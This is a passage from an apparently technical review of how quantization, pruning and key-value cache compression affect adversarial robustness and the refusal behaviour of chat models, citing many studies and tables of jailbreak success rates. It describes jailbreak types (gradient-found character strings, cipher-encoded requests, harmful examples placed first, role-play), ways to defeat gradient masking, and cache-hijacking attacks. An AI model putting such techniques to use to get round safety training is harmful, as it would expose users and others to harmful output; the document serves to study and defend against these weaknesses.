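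All of this concerns rounded activations, but engineers often round only the weights of chat models. A linear layer with rounded weights still responds smoothly to every change in its input, so the rounding absorbs none of that change. Light rounding of weights may make little difference. When Sehwag and colleagues quantized their pruned, adversarially trained networks to 8 bits, clean and robust accuracy each fell by less than half a percentage point.

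### Too weak to follow the attack

Some jailbreaks require a capable model. A request written in a cipher only works if the model can decipher it, so damage that makes a model less capable can also make it harder to jailbreak.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Meets Safety*, found something similar when they compressed the key-value cache of chat models. This cache stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in every layer, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them as it writes a reply. Unlike the compression in the other studies, compressing the cache leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The researchers tried 50 harmful requests on four chat models of about 7 billion parameters, and counted a success only if a judge model gave the reply its top score. The table shows some of the success rates at the smallest cache tested for each attack.

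| Attack | Model | Full cache | Entries dropped | Entries merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters found by gradient search | Llama 2 | 54% | 16% | 32% |
| Request hidden inside another task | Vicuna | 82% | 32% | 20% |
| Request in a letter-shifting cipher | Qwen2.5 | 92% | 22% | 28% |
| Examples of harmful answers placed first | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

Ma and colleagues call the pattern in the first three rows "accidental robustness". They attribute it mainly to the loss of the harmful request rather than to general weakness. These attacks draw the model's attention away from the request and toward the disguise. Compression drops the entries that receive the least attention, so it removes the request.

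The compressed model's general weakness probably also contributes to its robustness, at least when cache entries are merged. On a test of questions about long documents, merging cut Llama 2's score from 20.2 to 0.9, even with a cache of 1,024 entries. Those documents are much longer than the attack prompts, but a model weakened that much may well struggle with a cipher. Some of the robustness is therefore what Maple and colleagues would call vacuous.

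The last row shows how much the protection depends on the attack. Before the researchers merged cache entries, Llama 2 refused every request that followed examples of harmful answers. After merging, the attack succeeded more often with 512 entries (34% of the time) than with 128, even though keeping 512 entries means less compression. The damage started in the first two layers, where merging blurred many tokens together. In later layers, harmful prompts no longer produced the activations that normally accompany a refusal.

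Attackers can also get compression to keep the content they need. *AnchorKV* (2026) points out that a role-play may raise the model's attention to the harmful request, which would then survive compression. *HijackKV* (2026) studies services that reuse cached text. Its malicious entries drew so much of the model's attention that four compression methods failed to remove their effect.

### Gradient masking

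The drop in the table's first row may have another cause. Ma and colleagues searched for the character strings on the model with its full cache, then used them against the compressed one. Their test shows that an attacker who doesn't know about the compression will do worse, but not how well an attacker could do by searching on the compressed model.

The same problem limits a result that otherwise fits the bottleneck idea. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers passed the activations of a layer in Google's Gemma-2 9B through a sparse autoencoder. Attacks designed for the original model worked 0.9% of the time with about 11 dictionary entries active at once, and 21.2% of the time with about 310. Tighter compression blocked more of these transferred attacks, but an attacker with a copy of the altered model could design attacks for it directly.

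Dropping a cache entry also changes the output in jumps, which makes it hard to search on the compressed model by gradient. This is the problem of gradient masking, and defensive distillation is the best-known example. In 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations*. The student had the same size as the teacher, so the method didn't compress anything, but it used the temperature that Hinton and colleagues had introduced for distillation. On one network, the defence cut the success rate of an attack from about 95% to below 0.5%. A simplified version with two classes shows why:

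1. An ordinary network might give the right class a score 5 higher than the wrong one, which corresponds to a probability of 99.3%. The gradient of the error with respect to that lead is 0.007. That is small, but enough to tell the attacker which pixels to change.
2. Suppose the student trains at a temperature of 20. Its scores are divided by 20 before they become probabilities, so to express the same confidence it has to learn a lead of 100.
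3. After training, the developer sets the temperature back to 1. The student now turns a lead of 100 into a probability so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient becomes exactly 0, and an attack that follows it has nowhere to go.
4. The boundary between the classes hasn't moved. If the attacker divides the scores by 20 again, every answer stays the same and the gradient comes back.

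In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) designed attacks that use a network's raw scores instead of its probabilities. The attacks succeeded on 100% of attempts, with or without defensive distillation.

Research on heavily quantized networks followed a similar pattern. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018) studied networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. These networks resisted some attacks better than full-precision ones, but the researchers noticed that large raw scores could mask gradients, as in defensive distillation, and corrected for this in their tests. In *Improved Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) showed that rescaling the scores was enough for gradient attacks on quantized networks to succeed almost every time. Rounding the activations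 also masks gradients, but attackers can get around this by calculating the gradient as if there were no rounding.

Ordinary pruning is less prone to gradient masking, because a network with some weights set to zero responds as smoothly as before. Deleting activations at random each time the network runs does mask gradients, and Sehwag and colleagues note that this protects less when the attacker adapts. They tested their own pruned networks with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, up to 100 restarts and attacks that don't use gradients, and the pruned networks held up about as well as unpruned ones. Weak attacks can still make pruning appear to help, but gradient masking is seldom the most likely reason for an apparent gain.

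### Pruned classifiers with ordinary training

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, gave the first detailed case for pruning as protection. They began with linear classifiers, where setting weights to zero reduces the sum of the absolute weights and so limits the damage from attacks that shift every pixel slightly. Zero weights bring no such advantage against attacks limited by the total length of the change. Tests on handwritten digits supported this analysis. Sparse linear classifiers resisted the per-pixel attacks better, but did no better, and sometimes slightly worse, against the length-limited attacks.

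For networks with ReLUs, Guo and colleagues proved that deleting weights at random lowers an upper bound on the expected Lipschitz constant, for both kinds of attack. This is weak evidence that compression protects, since engineers don't delete weights at random, and an upper bound can fall while the true value stays the same. Their experiments were more persuasive because, when they repeatedly pruned and retrained digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers, robustness to both kinds of attack rose until pruning reached a threshold, then fell sharply.

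Accuracy on attacked images could start to fall while clean accuracy was still high. One experiment used a penalty to make more of a digit classifier's activations zero. The network classified 28.6% of attacked images correctly with 45% of its activations at zero, 39.9% with 76% at zero, and 21.0% with 95% at zero. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.0% and 98.3% throughout.

Two digit classifiers from earlier work on pruning show that pruning's apparent effect on robustness can depend on the test. The first, with 98% of its weights removed, was more accurate than the original under a single-step attack (38.2% against 26.6%), but the average change needed to fool it was a fifth smaller. The second, with 99% of its weights removed, did worse than the original on both measures.

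Merkle and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with four architectures, nine pruning methods, three attacks and four budgets for each attack. They repeatedly retrained each network and removed half of its remaining weights. The table gives results for their ResNet-18, trained on ten ImageNet classes and pruned by removing the smallest weights across the whole network. The PGD budgets, on the 0–255 colour scale, are tiny because the network had no adversarial training.

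| Weights removed | Clean accuracy | PGD, budget 0.5 | PGD, budget 1 | Up to 70 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.6% | 55.2% | 34.8% | 47.7% |
| 50% | 86.2% | 56.9% | 37.7% | 48.4% |
| 75% | 86.6% | 56.3% | 34.7% | 46.2% |
| 87.5% | 86.8% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 38.7% |
| 94% | 86.0% | 42.8% | 15.8% | 25.1% |

Robustness rose slightly when half the weights were removed. These gains are hard to distinguish from chance, since an accuracy near 50% on the 256 test images has a standard error of about 3 points. Averaging over five training runs and attacking the same images each time makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The losses when 94% of the weights were removed are far too large to be chance. Accuracy under the stronger PGD attack fell by more than half while accuracy on clean images did not fall, so a general decline in ability can't explain the drop.

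The type of attack also mattered. Against an attack that limits the total length of the change to the image, ResNet-18 was more robust with whole filters (the small pattern detectors in an image network) removed than it was unpruned, even at high compression rates. Merkle and colleagues had no explanation for this.

Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, proposed pruning as a defence. They removed about 10% of the filters in a 56-layer network and retrained it on clean CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy under a single-step attack rose from 21.6% to 25.3%, and the best of five ways to choose the filters gave a gain of 4.3 points. VGG16, a shallower network, lost 2.2 points. Jordao and Pedrini suggest that deeper networks benefit more because they have more spare capacity.

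These results don't conflict with Merkle and colleagues', because 10% is light pruning. But the only attack in these experiments that uses the network's gradients is a single-step one. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, a single-step attack left accuracy 10 points higher than PGD did. A gain of 3 or 4 points could be a real improvement, or the pruned network's loss could curve a little more between the starting image and the end of the step.

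### Pruned classifiers with adversarial training

Pruning a network that is already robust is a harder test, because the network has more robustness to lose. Most earlier methods removed the weights with the smallest magnitudes. Sehwag and colleagues instead gave every weight an importance score, trained the scores on attacked images and deleted the weights that scored lowest. They then retrained the remaining weights, again on attacked images.

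On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained VGG16 had a clean accuracy of 82.7% and a robust accuracy of 51.9%. Removing 90% of its weights lowered these to 80.5% and 49.5%, and removing 99% lowered them to 73.2% and 41.7%. The two losses at 99% are similar in percentage points (9.5 and 10.2), but clean accuracy fell by 11% of its starting value and robust accuracy by 20%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 99% of its weights removed lost 29 points of clean accuracy and 19 points of robust accuracy, or 48% and 59% of their starting values.

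So whether robustness "fell faster" depends on the unit. A more useful figure is the share of correct answers that the attack overturns. This share rose from 37% to 43% for VGG16 and from 47% to 59% for ResNet-50. At 90% pruning, the share hardly changed for VGG16. Heavy pruning made these networks more vulnerable relative to their accuracy, but by less than the raw drop in robust accuracy suggests.

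On SVHN, the house-number dataset, removing 90% of the weights from one wide network raised its clean accuracy by 0.9 points and its robust accuracy by 2.7 points.

### What stronger attacks left standing

By 2024 there were 26 pruning methods designed to preserve robustness. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Pruning* that only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that usually finds more adversarial examples than PGD alone. Some studies had even run PGD for fewer than ten steps. Piras and colleagues obtained working code for 11 methods and attacked the pruned networks with AutoAttack. Where they could compare results, the original papers had overestimated robust accuracy by 1.7 to 6.4 points.

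An overestimate changes the case for or against pruning only if it is larger for pruned networks than for unpruned ones. For five of the methods, Piras and colleagues also attacked the network as it was before pruning. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8. (They couldn't fully reproduce the published results of MAD.)

| Method | Unpruned | 90% removed | 95% removed | 99% removed |
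|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |

Every pruned network was less robust than the original, but the losses at 99% pruning ranged from 4 points to more than 20. HARP, which learns how much to remove from each layer, lost no more robustness between 90% and 99%. Its clean accuracy rose from 81.3% to 83.1%, so a general decline in performance can't explain its 4-point loss of robustness either.

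On SVHN, moderate pruning still improved robustness in some cases. A ResNet-18 pruned with HARP rose from 42.1% robust accuracy to 46.0% with 95% of its weights removed, then fell to 34.4% with 99% removed. Clean accuracy was above 90% at every stage. Piras and colleagues had trouble training several methods on SVHN and rely mainly on their CIFAR-10 results, so this is weaker evidence, but robust accuracy rises and then falls as it does in Guo and colleagues' curves.

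They also found that a simple method captures much of the benefit of the complicated ones. Deleting the smallest weights, with the same share from each layer, left ResNet-18 with 30.0% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity. Letting the share vary between layers by a simple formula raised this to 37.0%, ahead of MAD and PwoA and level with RADMM. Barsbey and colleagues saw a similar benefit from uneven pruning, so the distribution of pruning across a network can matter about as much as the total amount.

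### Why extreme pruning is different

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, tried to reconcile the two halves of the curve. They argue that moderate pruning shrinks the weight matrices and so limits how far the network can magnify a change to its input, as in Guo and colleagues' theorem. Extreme pruning leaves some rows or columns all zeros. The smallest singular value then drops to zero, and the condition number (the largest singular value divided by the smallest) becomes infinite.

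A layer like this can be fragile even if it magnifies nothing. Suppose an image has length 10 and a layer passes it on unchanged. An attack of length 1 then alters the output by 10%. Now suppose pruning blocks every direction but one, and the image's component in that direction has length 1. An attack of length 1 in the same direction is now as large as what remains of the image, so it alters the output by 100%, even though the layer's Lipschitz constant hasn't risen.

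Their formal result is less convincing than this picture. They prove that

$$\frac{L}{2\|W\|} \le \kappa(W)$$

where L is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap between two class scores, W stands for the weights and κ is the condition number. They reason that as pruning shrinks W, the left side grows and forces κ up. But their proof treats the network as a single linear layer, which can't magnify a change by more than the norm of W. The left side is therefore never greater than 1, and a condition number is never less than 1, so the inequality holds however much the engineer prunes. It doesn't show that a rising condition number causes the damage.

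The condition number also doesn't show whether a lost direction mattered to the network. Deleting a neuron that contributes nothing makes the condition number infinite without harming the network. Still, it rose in heavily pruned networks, and penalizing it together with the size of the weights made those networks significantly more robust. This fits the work of Savostianova and colleagues on low-rank training, where evening out the singular values recovered most of the lost robustness.

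### What retraining contributes

Nearly all these studies retrain the network after pruning, so they measure the combined effect of both steps. Jordao and Pedrini gave their pruned CIFAR-10 networks 200 further passes through the training images and compared them with the original, so the extra training may have produced the gain. They also trained a network of the same pruned shape from random weights, and it gained between 1.6 and 3.6 points, depending on how long they trained it. So extra training can't fully explain the gain. Nor can the removal of harmful weights, because a network trained from scratch never had them. For this network, being slightly smaller seems to have been enough to produce a gain.

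The images used in retraining also matter. Barsbey and colleagues found that retraining restores clean accuracy much better than robust accuracy, even when it includes attacked images. Merkle and colleagues retrained only on clean images, which may be why their heavily pruned networks recovered fully on clean images but not under attack. Retraining adjusts a network to improve accuracy on the images used, so clean images alone don't train it to keep its answers stable under attack.

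With adversarial training, it also helps to start with a large network and shrink it. Sehwag and colleagues compared three ways to produce a VGG16 classifier with 1% of the usual number of weights. Training the small network from scratch gave a robust accuracy of 24.6%, deleting the smallest weights of a large network and retraining gave 34.1%, and their own method gave 41.7%. All three networks have the same number of weights, so size alone can't explain the 17-point difference.

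## The argument that weak safety training, not compression, is the cause

Developers first train a chat model to predict enormous amounts of text, then use a much smaller set of examples to teach it which requests to decline. The weak-training argument is that refusal learned this way is so fragile that many small changes to the model can disrupt it. Compression would then be blamed only because engineers make that change most often.

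There is good evidence that safety training mainly changes how a reply begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training alters the model's probabilities mostly for the first few tokens. When they took a model without safety training and only made it more likely to open with a refusal, it became about as safe as a safety-trained one. If anything leads a safety-trained model to open without refusing, little remains to stop it from giving a harmful answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models this way.

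A model seems to keep recognizing harm well into a reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the model's turn and inserted it partway through a reply. The activations at that marker separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the longer the reply had run. So the weak point in safety training may be the step from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

### A simple model of thin margins

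As an illustration, suppose that a model scores refusing and complying, and does whichever scores higher. Refusal leads by a margin m. Compression adds a random error to this lead, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the model switches to complying is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi(-m/s)$$

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, the chance is 2.3%. With m = 1 and s = 1, it is 15.9%, and with m = 3 and s = 1, it is 0.13%.

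Doubling the error multiplies the flips by seven when m is 1, and by about fifty when m is 3 (from 0.13% to 6.7%). As compression gets heavier, it can therefore look harmless at first, then break refusal quite suddenly. If a jailbreak cuts the lead from 3 to 1 and s = 1, the compressed model would lose 15.9% of its refusals on jailbreaks, compared with 0.13% on plain requests, even though the error is unrelated to attacks.

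The formula depends only on the size of the error, so random noise of the same size should do as much harm as rounding. The error is also as likely to favour refusal as compliance, so a compressed model should start refusing some prompts that the original answered. Refusals can still fall overall, because a model that refuses most harmful prompts has more refusals that can become answers. If a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and answers 100, all with a margin of 1, a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 turns about 20 refusals into answers and 2 answers into refusals.

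### What measured margins look like

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, tested the same formula on reward models, which score replies to help train chat models or pick the best of several answers. The margin here is the difference between two replies' scores. They rounded eight reward models to 4 bits and checked which reply scored higher in each of 2,985 pairs. In one model with a billion parameters, the higher-scoring reply changed in 119 pairs, 60 from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right, so the model's accuracy hardly changed.

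As the formula implies, flips were concentrated at small margins, with 89% to 100% of them occurring where the margin was less than twice the standard deviation of the error. But the formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of reward model and rounding method. For chat models acting as judges, it sometimes predicted too few, because some preferences flipped despite margins three to five times the error. In the worst case, it predicted 23.6% when the true figure was 37.6%. Near the boundary, wrong preferences flipped 1.5 to 3 times as often as right ones, so the net loss was smaller than in the 20-to-2 example.

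Rounding can also shift all the margins in the same direction. In the small network that *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) examines, it lowered every margin by roughly the same amount, 0.02 at 8 bits and 1.23 at 3 bits, plus noise that grew as precision fell. In the formula, with m = 1 and s = 0.5, a shift of 0.5 toward compliance raises the chance of losing a refusal from 2.3% to 15.9% and cuts the chance of the opposite flip to 0.13%. If rounding did this to refusal in general, compression would have an effect of its own beyond adding noise.

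Chat models' margins seem to vary widely. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B refused 98% of plainly harmful requests at every quantized precision from 5.2 bits per weight down to 1.1. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) rounded the key-value cache instead of the weights. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2 bits, the kind of sudden break that the formula allows. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B complied with 55% of the unsafe requests it had refused before, and its refusals of safe requests also rose, from 2% to 85%.

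Xu and colleagues think such collapses depend on more than the size of the error. In some models, refusal depends on small values, which rounding distorts most when a few very large values widen the spacing between rounding levels. Two errors of the same overall size could then do very different amounts of harm, depending on which values they affect.

### Rounding compared with noise of the same size

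Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested the prediction about equal noise on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. In a "forced start" test, each model received 562 harmful requests and, for each one, had to continue a compliant reply from its first eight tokens. In a "free start" test, each model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. A judge model decided whether each reply complied with the prompt.

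Kaya first measured how much the results vary without any important change to the models. Rounding to 8 bits barely affected how well the models predicted text, yet the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of forced-start prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall rates moved by at most 1.2 percentage points. Because a changed verdict on one prompt is not evidence of a real effect, Kaya looked only at shifts in the overall rate.

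Rounding to 4 bits caused two clear shifts, in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time after a forced start, up from 18.0%. The increase was 19 points by Kaya's own labels, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the jailbreaks from a free start, down from 45.0%. But it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognizing harm. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

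Kaya then built altered copies of the two models that had shifted. One copy had the sign of every rounding error reversed. In the earlier example, rounding the weights −0.80, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02 gave errors of 0, −0.03, +0.03 and −0.02, so reversing the signs would give weights of −0.80, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.04. Three copies had the original rounding errors shuffled within each group of 64 weights. Three more had bell-shaped random noise, scaled so that each row of a weight matrix changed by as much as it does under rounding. Another copy had half the real error, and one had twice the real error. The table shows the change in compliance rate, in percentage points.

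| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Errors reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Errors shuffled, three copies | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three copies | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six shuffled and random copies averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B, neither clearly different from zero. The real rounding errors produced shifts 5.8 and 9.1 points above those averages. Their effect grew almost in proportion to their size and changed direction when Kaya reversed them, although neither reversed copy differed significantly from the original model. So these two shifts came from the particular pattern of errors. If any disturbance of that size weakened refusal, the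 random copies should have become more compliant too.

But the study doesn't show that 4-bit rounding itself weakens refusal. AWQ, which uses the same number of bits per weight, changed Qwen2.5-3B's compliance by +4.8 points and left Llama-3.2-3B's almost unchanged. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for running models on personal computers, shifted neither. How well a version predicted text didn't reliably indicate how its compliance had changed, either. Applying half of the real rounding error made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant but barely affected its predictions.

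The margin model needs a correction to fit these results. It draws a new error for each prompt, but a compressed model has one fixed set of errors that affects every prompt and can shift many responses in the same direction. Random noise can do this too, as one noisy copy of Llama-3.2-3B was 6.5 points more compliant than the original. Each copy may therefore lean toward refusal or compliance even if the average shift over many copies is zero.

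Real rounding could be just another random draw. Kaya built the full set of controls only for the two cases where rounding had already produced a large shift, so that shift was likely to stand out beside six random draws. Across all three models and both tests, the six shifts from 4-bit rounding average −0.7 points, which is close to what harmless noise would give, although three small models are too few to settle the question. Llama-3.2-3B's shuffled copies averaged nearly half the real shift, so the exact position of each error may not explain all of it.

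Other evidence suggests that rounding has a larger effect than random noise would. Kaya cites a comparison by Razan and Shivam, limited to the first token of the reply, in which a random-noise model predicted fewer flips than 4-bit rounding actually caused. The refusals that broke were the original model's weakest, as expected if weak training is the cause.

### Training safety to withstand changes

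If thin safety training is the cause, better safety training should protect a model of the same size. *Aligned but Fragile* tests this on Llama-3-8B. The researchers first gave the model 100 more steps of ordinary safety training, then ten steps of a method meant to make the result more stable. In each of those ten steps, they shift the weights slightly in a random direction v, measure the safety error f, shift them the opposite way and measure it again. The update follows

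$$g = \frac{f(\theta + \beta v) - f(\theta - \beta v)}{2\beta}\, v$$

where θ stands for the weights and β for the size of the shift. If the error is 0.50 on one side and 0.40 on the other, the weights move toward the second side. Over many directions, this lowers the average error in the neighbourhood of the current weights as well as the error at one point, so a small disturbance should do less damage.

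The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Perplexity measures how badly the original model predicts text under each disturbance, so lower is better.

| Disturbance | Perplexity | Original model | After ordinary safety training | After ten stability steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Weights at 4 bits | 9.0 | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
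| Weights and activations at 4 bits | 13.9 | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| Noise in the weights | 20.8 | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Noise in the activations | 12.3 | 20.3% | 15.3% | 14.4% |

Ordinary safety training removed most of the damage from rounding the weights, cutting it from 10.3 points to 2.3. The rounded version of the retrained model was safer than the original at full precision. General performance fell slightly, with perplexity rising from 8.3 to 9.4 and average accuracy on general tests falling from 67.8% to 66.5%. The stability steps removed the remaining damage from rounding but did not protect against noise in the weights. That is odd for a method based on random shifts, and it leaves some doubt about why the steps help.

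Every disturbance in the table made the original model less safe, whereas Kaya's random copies showed no such trend. This may be partly because Llama-3-8B initially refused about nine in ten requests, so it had many refusals to lose. But rounding the weights doubled the success rate while hardly affecting text prediction, whereas weight noise raised it by only 6 points despite hurting prediction far more. The researchers didn't match the size of the noise to the rounding error, so this evidence is weaker than Kaya's, but it also suggests that rounding does more to some models' safety than a generic disturbance would. In Qwen2-7B, the study's second model, rounding lowered the success rate from 29.7% to 27.7%.

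With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Qwen2-7B's perplexity rose from 7.6 to 3,232, and the judges' results no longer matched. The attack success rate was 100% according to a judge that checks for refusal phrases and 0% according to the HarmBench classifier.

### Spreading refusal over more of the network

Refusal can depend on a small share of a model's weights. If so, a compression error in those weights could do much more harm than its size suggests, and a compression method that happens to spare them would do little harm. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to make refusal less concentrated in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. During extra safety training, they switched off the neurons that refusal relied on most, a few at a time, so the rest of the network had to learn to refuse without them. They then switched all the neurons back on,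 so each model kept its original size.

The retrained models were much harder to jailbreak with ordinary prompts, even though their training included no jailbreaks. The table shows averages over ten ways of rewording harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.6% | 13.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 53.1% | 33.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 68.8% | 27.2% |
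| Llama-3-8B | 48.3% | 17.8% |

Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 2 points in one model and stayed level or fell in the others. Scores on four of the five general tests changed by less than 4 points, and the fifth, a test of truthfulness, rose by 9 to 14 points.

More safety training alone might have achieved some of this. On Gemma-2-2B, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko repeated the training without switching off any neurons, then attacked the model by disabling the neurons that mattered most for refusal. On a scale from 0 to 1, the attack scored 0.71 against the original model, 0.52 after the plain training and 0.23 after the full method. Switching off random neurons during training gave 0.50, so most of the full method's gain over plain training came from the choice of neurons. They didn't repeat this comparison with jailbreak prompts, and it is unclear how much of the improvement in the table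 comes from spreading refusal out. They also didn't quantize or prune the retrained models in the usual way, which would show whether less concentrated refusal survives compression better.

### Could limited capacity be why safety is thin?

The weak-training argument seems to compete with the interference and capacity arguments, in which the cause is a shortage of dimensions or parameters. In both retraining studies, models with 2 to 8 billion parameters became much safer without growing and lost little general ability. They had the capacity for stronger refusal than their developers had given them, which is a serious problem for the claim that refusal is weak because the network has no spare capacity.

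Still, size may affect how large a model's margins can get. Shewale and colleagues found that the error from 4-bit rounding, relative to the typical spread of the margins, fell from 0.34 to 0.10 as reward models in one family grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, so the margin model's m/s was larger in the larger models. Xu and colleagues found that Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals when they rounded its cache to 4 bits, while a 24-billion-parameter model from the same company remained safe. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko retrained two Llama models, and the smaller one stayed easier to jailbreak.

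Crowding could produce this pattern in two ways. If refusal shares directions with many other features, interference may keep m small however long the safety training lasts. Crowding could also increase s, because an error in weights that serve several features would disturb all of them, including refusal. But larger models often differ from smaller ones in training too, so the pattern doesn't prove that size is the cause.

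Researchers could test the two explanations by training networks of several widths on the same text, giving them all the same safety training, and then extending that training. If the margins grow equally at every width and other abilities don't suffer, too little training explains the thin safety. If the narrow networks stop improving sooner, or improve only by losing other abilities, capacity is the limit. Bereska and colleagues saw something like the second outcome in image classifiers, where narrow networks became robust by giving up features.

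The same test would work on a model that has lost refusals through compression. Developers could repeat the safety training on the compressed model without restoring any of the removed weights or bits of precision. If refusal recovered fully without harming other abilities, that would mean compression had only disturbed it. If recovery stalled, or did more harm to other abilities the more heavily the model was compressed, that would mean the smaller network no longer had the capacity for it.

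## Whether quantization makes chat models easier to jailbreak

Rounding changes each weight in a chat model only slightly, so the interference and compressibility arguments predict little harm unless quantization is severe. The weak-training argument predicts harm mainly in models whose refusals were already unreliable. Enough measurements now exist to check both predictions, but most use harmful requests without a jailbreak, so they measure refusal more than resistance to attack.

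In an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three language models and scored the results on eight aspects of trustworthiness. Models quantized to 4 bits were about as trustworthy as the originals, and moderate quantization sometimes improved their scores on ethics and fairness. Trustworthiness fell significantly at 3 bits, and Hong and colleagues warned that tests of ordinary performance would not reveal the loss. Later studies mostly agree with these results at very low precision, but they found much more variation at 4 bits.

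### From 8 bits to 2

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized versions of six open models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters, using eight formats. Six of the formats belong to GGUF, a family of file formats for running models on personal computers. The other two are AWQ and GPTQ. GPTQ rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error. The study gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, and used Google's Gemma 3 12B to judge whether they refused.

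| Format | Nominal bits | Versions tested | Largest change in refusal rate | Kept quality but lost refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (GGUF) | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Q6_K (GGUF) | 6 | 6 | 1.8 points | 0 |
| Q5_K_M (GGUF) | 5 | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q4_K_M (GGUF) | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| Q3_K_S (GGUF) | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| Q2_K (GGUF) | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points | 2 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points | 3 |
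| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points | 4 |

Quantizing models to GGUF formats changed their refusal rates by less than 3 percentage points at 4 bits or more, and by much more below 4 bits. But some models quantized with AWQ and GPTQ, which also use 4 bits, had their refusal rates change by more than 50 points, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine how much quantization affects refusals.

The last column counts versions whose text-quality score fell by about 2 points at most while refusals fell by at least 10 points. Kadadekar uses these versions as evidence that quantization can harm safety without harming ability. The refusal figures come from a direct count, not from the judge's verdicts. The evidence is uneven because the quality score, BERTScore, only measures how closely a model's text matches a reference text. Llama-3.2-1B lost more than 60 points of refusals under both AWQ and GPTQ,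 while its score rose by more than 8 points. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, which covers the same data, attributes this rise to degenerate, repetitive output, so quantization probably damaged the model's ability as well as its safety.

Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B are more convincing cases because AWQ and GPTQ lowered their refusal rates by 12 to 23 points while changing their quality scores by less than 1.5 points. When Xu and colleagues rounded Mistral-7B's key-value cache to 4 bits, its perplexity rose by only 3%, but it lost about 15% of its refusals.

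Some of the gap between GGUF and the other two methods may come from the software used to run the models. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files through one program and the AWQ and GPTQ files through others, and differences in how programs format the prompt can change how often a model refuses.

Kadadekar also examined the internals of 17 of the full-precision, AWQ and GPTQ versions. Refusal is closely tied to one direction in a model's activations, along which harmful requests differ from harmless ones. This direction hardly changed in any quantized version, including those that had largely stopped refusing (the cosine similarity stayed above 0.97). The neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts received 1.39 times as much rounding error as the rest, but this was equally true of the safe and the dangerous versions. A quantized model may therefore still recognize a harmful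 request and fail only at the step from recognition to refusal, which is the weak point according to the weak-training argument.

### No method is safest for every model

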